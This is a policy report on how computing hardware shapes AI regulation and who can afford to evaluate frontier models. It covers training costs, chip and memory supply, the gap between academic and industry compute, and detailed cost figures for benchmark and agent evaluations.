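# Compute access and AI regulation: who can evaluate frontier models, and what regulators can do through computing hardware

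## What are compute, a frontier model and an independent evaluation?

Compute is the computing power that companies and researchers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The word refers both to an amount of calculation and to the hardware that performs it. Few organisations can afford enough compute to build the most capable systems, known as frontier models. Governments learn most of what they know about these models from the companies that build them. One remedy is independent evaluation, in which people the developer neither employs nor directs test the models. Another is regulation through computing hardware, which several governments have already tried.

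### Chips, clusters and FLOP

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is made of simple, connected processing units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Anyone who has the finished weights can run and alter the model.

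Training a model takes a vast amount of simple arithmetic. Developers therefore use accelerator chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs), which perform many calculations at once. They connect thousands of these chips into a cluster with fast networking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

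Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. The abbreviation FLOPS can cause confusion between the two. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares FLOP to a stock and FLOP per second to a flow. A machine that performs one petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP) per second performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same machine would take almost 16,000 years to perform that many operations. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

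These figures understate what a developer needs, because developers also use compute for experiments, failed attempts and smaller models before the final run. Epoch AI found in 2026 that final training runs account for only a small fraction of developers' spending on compute for research and development.

### Running a model takes far less than training it

Each use of a finished model is called inference. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a single copy of a trained model needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips". Developers use more compute in total on inference than on training because they serve millions of people, but an evaluator is only one of those customers.

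Testing a finished model requires inference, some form of access to the model, staff who can design the tests and interpret the results, and time, but not the hardware that trained it.

Whether a tester needs AI chips depends on how they access the model. With API access, the tester sends inputs over the internet and receives outputs, usually for a fee that rises with the amount of text. The model runs on hardware that the developer owns or rents, so the tester needs no chips. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the tester has to own chips or rent them from a compute provider, usually a cloud company. But the tester can also look inside the model and modify it, which an API rarely allows.

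Inference also uses more compute than it used to. Many recent models produce long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and each step requires compute. Agent evaluations, in which the model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, require even more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites one leaderboard that spent about $40,000 on a single round of such tests, which is far less than a training run costs but a large sum for a university group. Supply is growing too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for this kind of inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute capacity in general.

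People do the rest of the work. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the steps. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators first decide what they want to measure and why. They then choose or adapt a set of test questions, decide how to prompt the model and score its answers, and write, run and debug the code. They also have to try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called capability elicitation, because a model may have an ability that it does not show under default settings. A hurried evaluator can therefore report that a model lacks a dangerous skill when a better prompt would have revealed it.

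The same document warns that outside evaluators "will often be resource constrained", and leaves open whether versions of a test that use less compute count as good practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises guidance by France's national evaluation institute on working with limited time, compute, access and expertise. Nothing in that list suggests that compute always runs out first.

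### What makes a model a frontier model

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out that "frontier model" has no agreed definition. Some definitions apply the term to the most capable models. Others also require that a model could pose severe risks to public safety. Governments writing laws have often preferred a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, because a number is easier to administer than a judgement about a model's ability.

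In this report, a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at the time, and a developer is a company or body that trains one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define "near" as no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. They chose capability over computing power because it relates more directly to risk. Under this definition, a model can leave the frontier without changing, because others overtake it. If an evaluation takes a year, the model may no longer be at the frontier when the results are reported.

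### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

Developers test their models extensively, with access that outsiders seldom match. They hold the weights and the training records, and they can run versions of the model without its safety restrictions. The case for independent evaluation has to be that developers' knowledge is not enough when they have a stake in the results.

A developer that evaluates its own model has a conflict of interest, because it decides whether the model is safe to release while competing to release it first. Brundage and colleagues call this conflict structural, and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Someone who reads only the published results cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld the bad ones.

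Selective reporting is documented, at least for benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions on which companies compete. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and it was disclosed only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. The paper also cites research in which third parties often measured substantially lower scores than developers had reported.

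These cases show companies overstating how good their products are. With dangerous abilities, such as help in making a biological weapon, companies would instead be tempted to find little, though a flattering mathematics score doesn't prove that they do. Published reports contain too little detail to settle the question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with a checklist of details that a reader would need to judge chemical and biological tests. All three developers gave some of the details, many of them inconsistently, and a few items appeared in none of the reports.

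Brundage and colleagues point to safety problems that developers fixed after AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found them in tests before release. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes third-party assessments in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* as a way to confirm safety claims, apply independent methods and bring in expertise that a company lacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that thousands of people outside the companies are willing to look for risks, and that they come from places and backgrounds not represented among developers' staff.

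But all of them depend on the developer for access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that the companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays and what the public hears. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their labs with "employee-like" privileges. That could ease the access problem, but Kalkar and colleagues report that there were already disputes over publication and doubts about how much time and information the evaluators would get. If the company can direct the work or veto the findings, an embedded evaluator is not independent in the sense used here, even with good access.

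### Why regulators look to the hardware

A regulator who cannot rely on what developers disclose needs something else to observe or control. The standard argument for choosing compute comes from a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers at universities, policy institutes and OpenAI. They first argue that compute is important, since the amount used to train notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years and performance had improved predictably as it grew. They then argue that four properties make compute unusually easy to govern.

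Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a planned Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster would need more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. A facility of that size needs permits and a grid connection, and it usually shows up in satellite images, though the images don't show what is running inside.

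Compute is **excludable**, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, most crudely by unplugging it. Most developers rent their chips, so a cloud company can cut them off. Once information is public, no one can withhold it in this way. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

**Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Outsiders can also estimate compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* uses power capacity, financial filings and studies of data centres to estimate how many H100 chips would match the compute of each of five leading developers. These estimates are very uncertain, but it would be hard to produce even a rough figure for a research team's talent.

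A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chipmaking. TSMC uses these machines to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A rule that binds a few firms can therefore reach almost every large cluster in the world.

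Data and algorithms, the other main technical ingredients of a model, are harder to regulate than compute. A company can keep them secret, but once they are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and one person's use does not prevent another's. Sastry and colleagues rate the ingredients and the trained model as follows, based on their judgement rather than measurements.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
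|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

They see three uses for compute in governance:

- *Visibility* is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, for instance because cloud companies must report very large computing jobs.
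- *Allocation* means changing who gets AI capabilities and for what purpose, as the United States did when it set up a pilot of publicly owned compute for researchers, an example from Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*.
- *Enforcement* is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule, for instance by denying that actor further chips.

The argument shows that governments could do these things, not that they should. Four of the researchers, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, say so in their summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. They also note that several co-authors work at OpenAI and call suspicion of bias "healthy". The risks they list include leaks of private or commercial information and a dangerous concentration of power in whoever controls the chips. Controls on large amounts of compute would also miss some hazards. AlphaFold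 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with less than 10^23 FLOP, and a harmful specialised model might need no more.

Technical change since 2024 has somewhat weakened the argument. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the main training stage and from extra compute at the time of use. It also says that developers can now spread work across several sites, which makes them less dependent on a single large cluster. Frontier training runs are still conspicuous, but a regulator who watches only the largest runs will see a shrinking share of the work that makes models more capable.

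The four properties also apply much more to large clusters than to the few dozen chips that run one copy of a model. A copy that small is hard to trace once the weights have leaked or the developer has published them, so Sastry and colleagues want oversight to begin during training. Because a copy needs so few chips, evaluators with modest budgets can afford the hardware for many tests, provided that someone grants them access.

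That leaves two questions. Does scarce compute keep outsiders from understanding frontier models, or does a lack of money, staff or permission stop them first? What can a regulator do about it without building a public lab, a state-funded organisation that trains its own frontier models?

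## Who has the hardware, and why is it scarce?

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The data cover chips from five makers and miss some owners, so the true share may differ somewhat. Everyone else shares the remaining 29 per cent, including smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Elon Musk's xAI, Chinese companies (whose access to the best chips is restricted by US export controls), and all the world's governments and universities. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists large cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers separately, but not public bodies. The share held by public bodies is unknown, though it must be well below 29 per cent.

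The companies that own the chips are mostly not the ones that train frontier models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI therefore estimates use separately, as an equivalent number of H100 chips. These are its figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
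| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, yet Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI. Google and Meta, for example, use some of their chips for other AI applications, and Google rents some to outside customers. An evaluator who wants a few dozen chips can therefore look well beyond the frontier developers, but the price depends on supply across the whole market. Supply is tight enough that Anthropic and Google now rent some capacity from SpaceX, a competitor.

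### From silicon wafer to power socket

Making an AI chip begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. For the most advanced chips, the industry depends on ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's factories. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, depends on TSMC's 5nm and 3nm processes, two recent generations of chipmaking technology. If TSMC has no spare capacity, Nvidia has few other manufacturers it can use.

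Before a finished processor can be used, it needs advanced packaging, which joins it closely to its memory, and a substrate, the layered base that carries power and signals to it. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that two packaging companies, Amkor and SPIL, were expanding their capacity for its products, and that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Kinsus expects to begin production in the second half of 2027 and to have the full additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028, so the expansion will take almost two years even with a guaranteed customer.

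Memory is also scarce. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces shortages across several industries to AI companies' demand for this memory. Long-term agreements and locked-in AI orders now absorb about half of all available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the two main kinds of memory chip, according to a December forecast by the market research firm IDC (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). IDC expects no relief until late 2028. Micron, one of the main memory makers, had committed most of its 2027 supply by October (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*).

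The memory shortage has spread to ordinary electronics. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost $682 in 2027, 16.5 per cent more than in 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). A university that buys servers or even ordinary computers now competes with data centres for the same memory. The shortage may not last, because memory makers have overbuilt after earlier ones, and Howell raises the risk of overcapacity this time too.

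The factories cannot catch up with demand. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about double the figure of a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so goods it sold for $100 cost about $25 to produce. Part of that margin pays for research and design, but a company with plentiful competition could hardly charge so much. Nvidia also reserves supply far ahead. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion. Buyers who can commit money years in advance have an advantage over public bodies that must wait for annual budgets and research groups that must wait for grants.

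AI chips also need electricity to run. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, roughly double their current consumption (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The agency counted 93 large AI sites with a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). That averages more than 500 megawatts a site, roughly twenty times the power of the 20,000-chip Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues used as their example in 2024. If all 93 sites ran at full power all year, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours.

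Many of these sites may open late or never. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the market's current peak demand, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IEA's findings. Better chips use much less electricity per unit of compute, but this only partly offsets the growth in computing. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the power capacity of its data centres grew more than ninefold, from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts.

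Morales calls power grids, rather than chips, the real bottleneck. This is plausible for a company that wants to open a 500-megawatt site in Virginia or Texas, though the sold-out memory and the two-year wait for substrates suggest that chips would soon become the limit if the grid problem were solved. Neither explanation fits a small evaluator very well. Four servers with eight H100s each draw about 41 kilowatts, which many universities could supply in an existing machine room. For a buyer this size, scarcity mostly means high prices and low priority for delivery.

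### What a frontier cluster and a training run cost

Developers rarely publish the cost of a single cluster or training run, but OpenAI's spending gives a way to estimate both. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, about three times its 2025 budget, which implies that it spent about $17 billion in 2025. During 2025 its fleet grew from about 386,000 to 1,743,000 H100 equivalents, an average of just over one million if the growth was steady. Dividing the spending by the average fleet gives about $16,000 a year for each H100 equivalent, or $1.80 an hour.

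At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents costs about $1.6 billion a year. OpenAI buys in bulk on long contracts, so a smaller customer would probably pay more.

The same hourly rate gives a rough cost for a training run like that of Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at most. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose that they reach 40 per cent of that speed:

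- 5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) = 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours.
- 350 million chip-hours × $1.80 = about $630 million.

A cluster of 100,000 chips would need almost five months to train Grok 4. If the chips reached only 30 per cent of their top speed, the cost would rise to more than $800 million. These figures are rough, and xAI, which trained the model on its own hardware, may have paid a quite different amount. But they are consistent with the "hundreds of millions of dollars" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They exclude salaries, data and the experiments that take up most of a developer's research compute.

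Annual budgets are a better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier, and they are rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. A government could pay for one training run of this size, but paying for the next several, each larger than the last, is much harder. This matters for the proposal to build a public lab.

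### How universities fell behind

Universities once built many of the largest models themselves. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measures how that changed and examines what the change means for outside scrutiny. An earlier article in *Science* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) discusses industry's growing influence on AI research.

Their main evidence is a dataset of 650 notable machine learning models, each of which advanced the state of the art, had historical importance or was among the most cited of its period. They left out models that were notable only because many people used them, since companies can reach users more easily than universities can and would have been over-represented. They called a model large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic labs produced about 65 per cent of large-scale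 models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of industry researchers produced around 81 per cent.

The fall doesn't simply reflect the growth of models in general, because "large-scale" is relative to the period. Collaborations between universities and companies have produced about a fifth of large-scale models since 2012, but very few academic teams could build one on their own. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters (roughly, weights) that appeared in 2022, industry labs alone produced 16 and academic institutions alone produced one. The largest self-supervised model from an academically led team, the protein model ProtT5-XXL, used less than 1 per cent of the compute of industry's largest model, even though the team had supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

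A second dataset covers more ordinary research. Besiroglu and colleagues recorded the hardware described in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Around 30 per cent of industry teams had better equipment than the best academic set-ups, though some had no more than academics did. The evidence on how much compute went into training is thinner, because the researchers sampled 519 papers and could work out a figure for only 109 models.

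These data stop in 2022, and frontier developers have grown much larger since. To keep pace with OpenAI, a university group with 64 H100s at the end of 2023 would have needed almost 1,100 by the end of 2025. Some universities may have managed this, and public research computers have helped others, but the gap has very probably widened.

### Did compute push academics out?

Besiroglu and colleagues also tested whether academics retreat from the research areas that need the most compute. They counted words such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "distributed computing" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. A 10 per cent rise in these words was associated with a 1.73 per cent fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. The fall was steeper in language modelling, at 2.76 per cent.

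This association could have several causes. If machine translation became profitable, for example, companies would hire researchers, buy GPUs and publish more papers. Compute words would become more common and the academic share of papers would fall, even if no academic lacked chips and academics published as many papers as before. The counting method could add to the effect. Compute words grew by 33.0 per cent in industry abstracts but only 17.8 per cent in academic ones, so a subfield that attracts companies will tend to look more compute-intensive.

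The word list also causes some problems. Besiroglu and colleagues drew it from the abstracts of papers about models that used at least 10^19 FLOP, and it includes "GPT" and "Megatron", the names of models that companies built. They report that the result holds under reasonable changes to the list. That makes it less likely that a few odd words produced the pattern, but it doesn't separate the effect of scarce compute from the effects of other things that companies bring to a field. A stronger test would follow similar research groups after only some of them received a large grant of GPU time.

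The paper gives four reasons for the divide. Academics have less money to buy or rent chips, and companies often get cheap or free access to data centres. Universities also lack engineers who can run large clusters, and many academics prefer questions that need little compute, because small improvements in a well-explored area interest companies more than they do scientists. More chips would do little about these last two reasons. Still, China's experience suggests that money matters a great deal. Chinese research organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry, with government-sponsored labs such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence supplying both funding and compute.

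### Does the divide also reduce scrutiny?

The paper argues more broadly that when universities fall behind, society loses criticism of AI models as well as inventions. If companies build nearly all the large models, they also decide what outsiders can see. They have commercial reasons to keep models and code private, and doing so makes them harder for outsiders to test. Companies also have reasons to look for faults, and they can observe how a product behaves with real users on a scale no university can match. But customers often can't judge the risks, and some of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Academics, especially those with tenure, have less to lose by publishing bad news. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, after which one of its authors at Google reportedly lost her job.

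The paper supports one link in this argument with data. In a sample of 565 NeurIPS papers, 94 presented new models, and 69 of those came with published code. After adjusting for the year and the number of authors, the odds that an all-industry team would release its code were about 22 per cent of the odds for an all-academic team. Since 81 per cent of the all-academic teams released their code, this implies a rate of about 49 per cent for all-industry teams. The sample is small and the standard error is large, so the true ratio of the odds could plausibly lie anywhere between 5 and 90 per cent. Companies probably do share less, but how much less is unclear. Code release is also a loose proxy for scrutiny, and the paper doesn't count critical evaluations, so it doesn't show that their number fell.

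A good reply to this argument is that academics don't have to train a large model to study one. Some of the evidence comes from the same paper. After Google released the weights of its language model BERT in 2018, researchers examined it so thoroughly that the work became known as "BERTology". The number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT and closely related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, about 3 per cent of the conference's papers. These researchers could start from a model that Google had already paid to train, just as people can now download an open-weight model and run it on a few rented chips.

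Cheap research of this kind still depends on which models companies choose to release, and Besiroglu and colleagues point out that these choices can steer what academics work on. Findings about an open-weight model may also not apply to a stronger model that its developer keeps private, and having a large cluster wouldn't give academics that model's weights. This may be why Besiroglu and colleagues, despite their emphasis on compute, recommend structured access and third-party audits as well as public computing for safety research. Under structured access, developers let researchers use a model in controlled ways without handing it over. Both structured access and audits depend mainly on the developer's permission and on someone to pay for the testers' time.

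## What does it cost to test a frontier model from outside?

Once a developer lets outsiders use its model, they can spend less than a dollar on a test or more than $100,000. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Companies charge for API access by the token, usually at a higher rate for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). The cost of an evaluation is roughly:

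**Cost = (tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token) + (GPU hours × hourly rent) + grading**

Testers pay for GPU hours when they rent chips to run an open-weight model, or when the task itself needs a GPU. Grading costs almost nothing if a program can check the answer, but a lot if an expert or another AI model has to read it.

For a small example, take Srivastava (2026), in *CFAgentBench*, who tested AI agents on the financial work of a construction company, such as coding invoices and checking payroll records in mock versions of the usual software. The test had 40 tasks and five attempts at each. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens. Input dominates because the agent sends the whole record of its work back to the model at every step. Suppose that a model charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million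 output tokens:

- 40 tasks × 5 attempts = 200 attempts.
- 200 attempts × 49,500 input tokens = 9.9 million tokens, which cost $29.70.
- 200 attempts × 1,500 output tokens = 0.3 million tokens, which cost $4.50.
- GPU rent is zero with API access.
- Grading is practically free, because a program compares the final state of the accounts with the correct one.

The total is $34.20. Srivastava's own estimates are about $35 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, $12 for the smaller Haiku 4.5 and $57 for Opus 4.8. The three open-weight models in the experiment cost between $0.78 and $2.98 each. The Claude estimates are based on the number of tokens DeepSeek used, and a model that reasons at length would use more.

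Forty tasks give only a rough score, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Srivastava plans a public test of 569 tasks, which would cut the margin to about four points. If each attempt used the same number of tokens, the larger test would cost about $490 in the example above. A university group could afford that without a special grant.

### Why one attempt is not enough

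The $40,000 round of agent tests mentioned earlier came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents. It covered nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The models made 21,730 attempts, at an average cost of $1.84 each. Hugging Face, which compiled these figures in April 2026, estimates that running every test eight times would cost about $320,000. That is about 0.05 per cent of the $630 million estimated above for a training run like Grok 4's.

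Costs vary enormously around the average. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that an agent answers with web search and other tools, running the full benchmark once cost between $7.80 and $2,829. Much of the difference comes from the price of the model. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The rest comes largely from the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and controls what information it receives at each step.

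Expensive scaffolds aren't reliably better. On a web navigation benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 to run and completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42 per cent. An evaluator who wants to see a model's best performance may therefore have to try several scaffolds and pay for a full set of runs with each.

Repeated runs matter because an agent makes dozens of decisions, and a small difference early on can change the later ones. This happens even when the tester turns off random sampling, as Srivastava did, because shared servers introduce tiny numerical differences. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 67 per cent of its attempts but completed only 38 per cent of the tasks all five times. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when all eight runs had to succeed.

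If every τ-bench task had the same independent 60 per cent chance of success, the agent would have passed fewer than 2 per cent of them eight times in a row. So it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. One attempt at each task isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart.

How to count successes depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that automates its payroll needs the agent to succeed every time, but someone testing for a dangerous ability needs to know whether the model can ever succeed, since an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds on average once in five attempts would fail a single-attempt test 80 per cent of the time, but would fail all of eight independent attempts only about 17 per cent of the time. A safety tester who saves money by running each task once therefore risks missing the ability.

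Repeating a bad test doesn't fix it, though. In the original version of τ-bench's airline section, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks. HAL's team found from its logs that one scaffold leaked test data, and removed that scaffold in December 2025. On two other benchmarks, errors in the test environment affected about 40 per cent of runs. HAL has since paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. People have to find faults like these, and the formula doesn't include the time they spend.

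### Tests in which the agent trains a model

Some tests need hardware even when the tester uses the model through an API. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch, with 12 hours on an A10, a modest data-centre GPU, for each. Hugging Face's figures for an agent that runs on OpenAI's o1 model break down as follows:

- Tokens: 20 papers × $400 = $8,000.
- GPU rent: 20 papers × 12 hours × $1.50 = $360.
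- Grading by a smaller model, o3-mini: 20 papers × $66 = $1,320.

This comes to $9,680, which Hugging Face rounds to about $9,500. The GPUs account for less than 4 per cent of it. The choice of grader affects the total far more, because grading with o1 itself would cost about $16,600, more than the rest of the evaluation. OpenAI, which built PaperBench, also offers a version that grades the code without running it. That costs about $4,200, but it can't show whether the code reproduces the results.

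Hardware accounts for a larger share of the cost of MLE-Bench, where agents enter 75 data science competitions and train models for up to 24 hours in each. One pass with o1-preview takes 1,800 GPU hours, which cost about $2,700, and tokens bring the total to about $5,500. Three passes with each of six models would cost close to $100,000.

RE-Bench, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has seven research engineering tasks. Each task allows up to eight hours on one to six H100s. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a full pass costs $140 to $840 in computing. METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts for comparison, and their hundreds of hours of work probably cost it much more than the GPUs.

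The tests that need the most computing power relative to the model being tested come from scientific machine learning. The Well, a benchmark for models that simulate physical systems, requires 80 separate training runs for each new model design, which take 960 H100 hours and cost about $2,400. These models are small and specialised, so evaluators of frontier models don't need to run the benchmark.

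### Prices in mid-2026

Most of the figures from HAL and PaperBench concern models from 2024 and 2025. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) provides newer prices. It tested 25 systems on 405 investigations of natural disasters. In a typical task, the agent has to find the relevant files among dozens of satellite products, weather records and official reports, and then calculate something from them. Claude Fable 5 scored 85 out of 100 overall and cost $3,271.57 for one pass, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 74 and cost $44.19.

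The $3,271.57 figure is probably too high because it applies one price to all tokens (405 tasks × 161,600 tokens × $50 per million tokens). In the same study's tests of another model, GPT-5.5, roughly 95 per cent of the tokens were input, which usually costs much less than output. With the same share of input, and input priced at a fifth of output, as it was for Claude Opus 4.1, the pass with Fable 5 would cost nearer $800. Discounts for text that the provider has already processed would lower the cost further.

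The price doesn't include the work of building the test. Six experts with doctorates and twenty undergraduates spent an average of more than 50 hours each on it, or over 1,300 hours in total. Cui and colleagues also used AI agents to look for ambiguities and errors in draft questions, which took more than 20 million tokens for each difficult question. An outside tester can avoid this work by reusing a public benchmark, but not if the questions must be secret so that developers can't train on them.

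Longer tasks cost more. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven models 36 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up GPU code, with time limits of two to twelve hours. Each model tried each task three times, in June and July 2026. An attempt cost $89.90 on average with Claude Opus 4.7, $16.50 with GPT-5.5 and $3.90 with LongCat-2.0, again without discounts for repeated input. The 108 attempts per model therefore cost about $9,700 for Opus and $420 for LongCat.

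The whole study used about $100,000 of inference. The main comparison of seven models would account for only about $35,000 of that, even if the two models whose average costs the text doesn't give had cost as much as Opus. Much of the rest presumably went to follow-up experiments, in which Li and colleagues changed the scaffold or let agents reuse lessons from earlier attempts, so explaining a model's score can cost more than measuring it.

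*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports June 2026 prices for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults that agents try to fix. The prices come from a public leaderboard, and the table lists them beside the other tests of agents.

| Test | What the price covers | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAgentBench | One model, 40 tasks, five attempts | $0.78–$57 | June 2026 |
| EarthVerse | One model, 405 tasks, one attempt | $43–$3,272 | August 2026 |
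| RE-Bench | Seven tasks, one attempt, GPU rent only | $140–$840 | April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | One model, 500 tasks, one attempt | $715–$935 | June 2026 |
| Research tasks of Li and colleagues | One model, 36 tasks, three attempts | $420–$9,700 | June–July 2026 |
| MLE-Bench | One model, 75 tasks, one attempt | $5,500 | April 2026 |
| PaperBench | One model, 20 papers, one attempt | $9,500 | April 2026 |
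| HAL | Nine models, nine benchmarks, one attempt | $40,000 | April 2026 |

A tester with a few hundred dollars can learn something useful about a frontier model, but cheap tests tend to use short tasks or weaker models. The long tasks that come closest to autonomous research cost thousands of dollars per model, and they take days if the developer limits how many requests a tester can send at once.

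### Why evaluation stays expensive while AI gets cheaper

Testing the best available model has become more expensive, even though AI prices are falling quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

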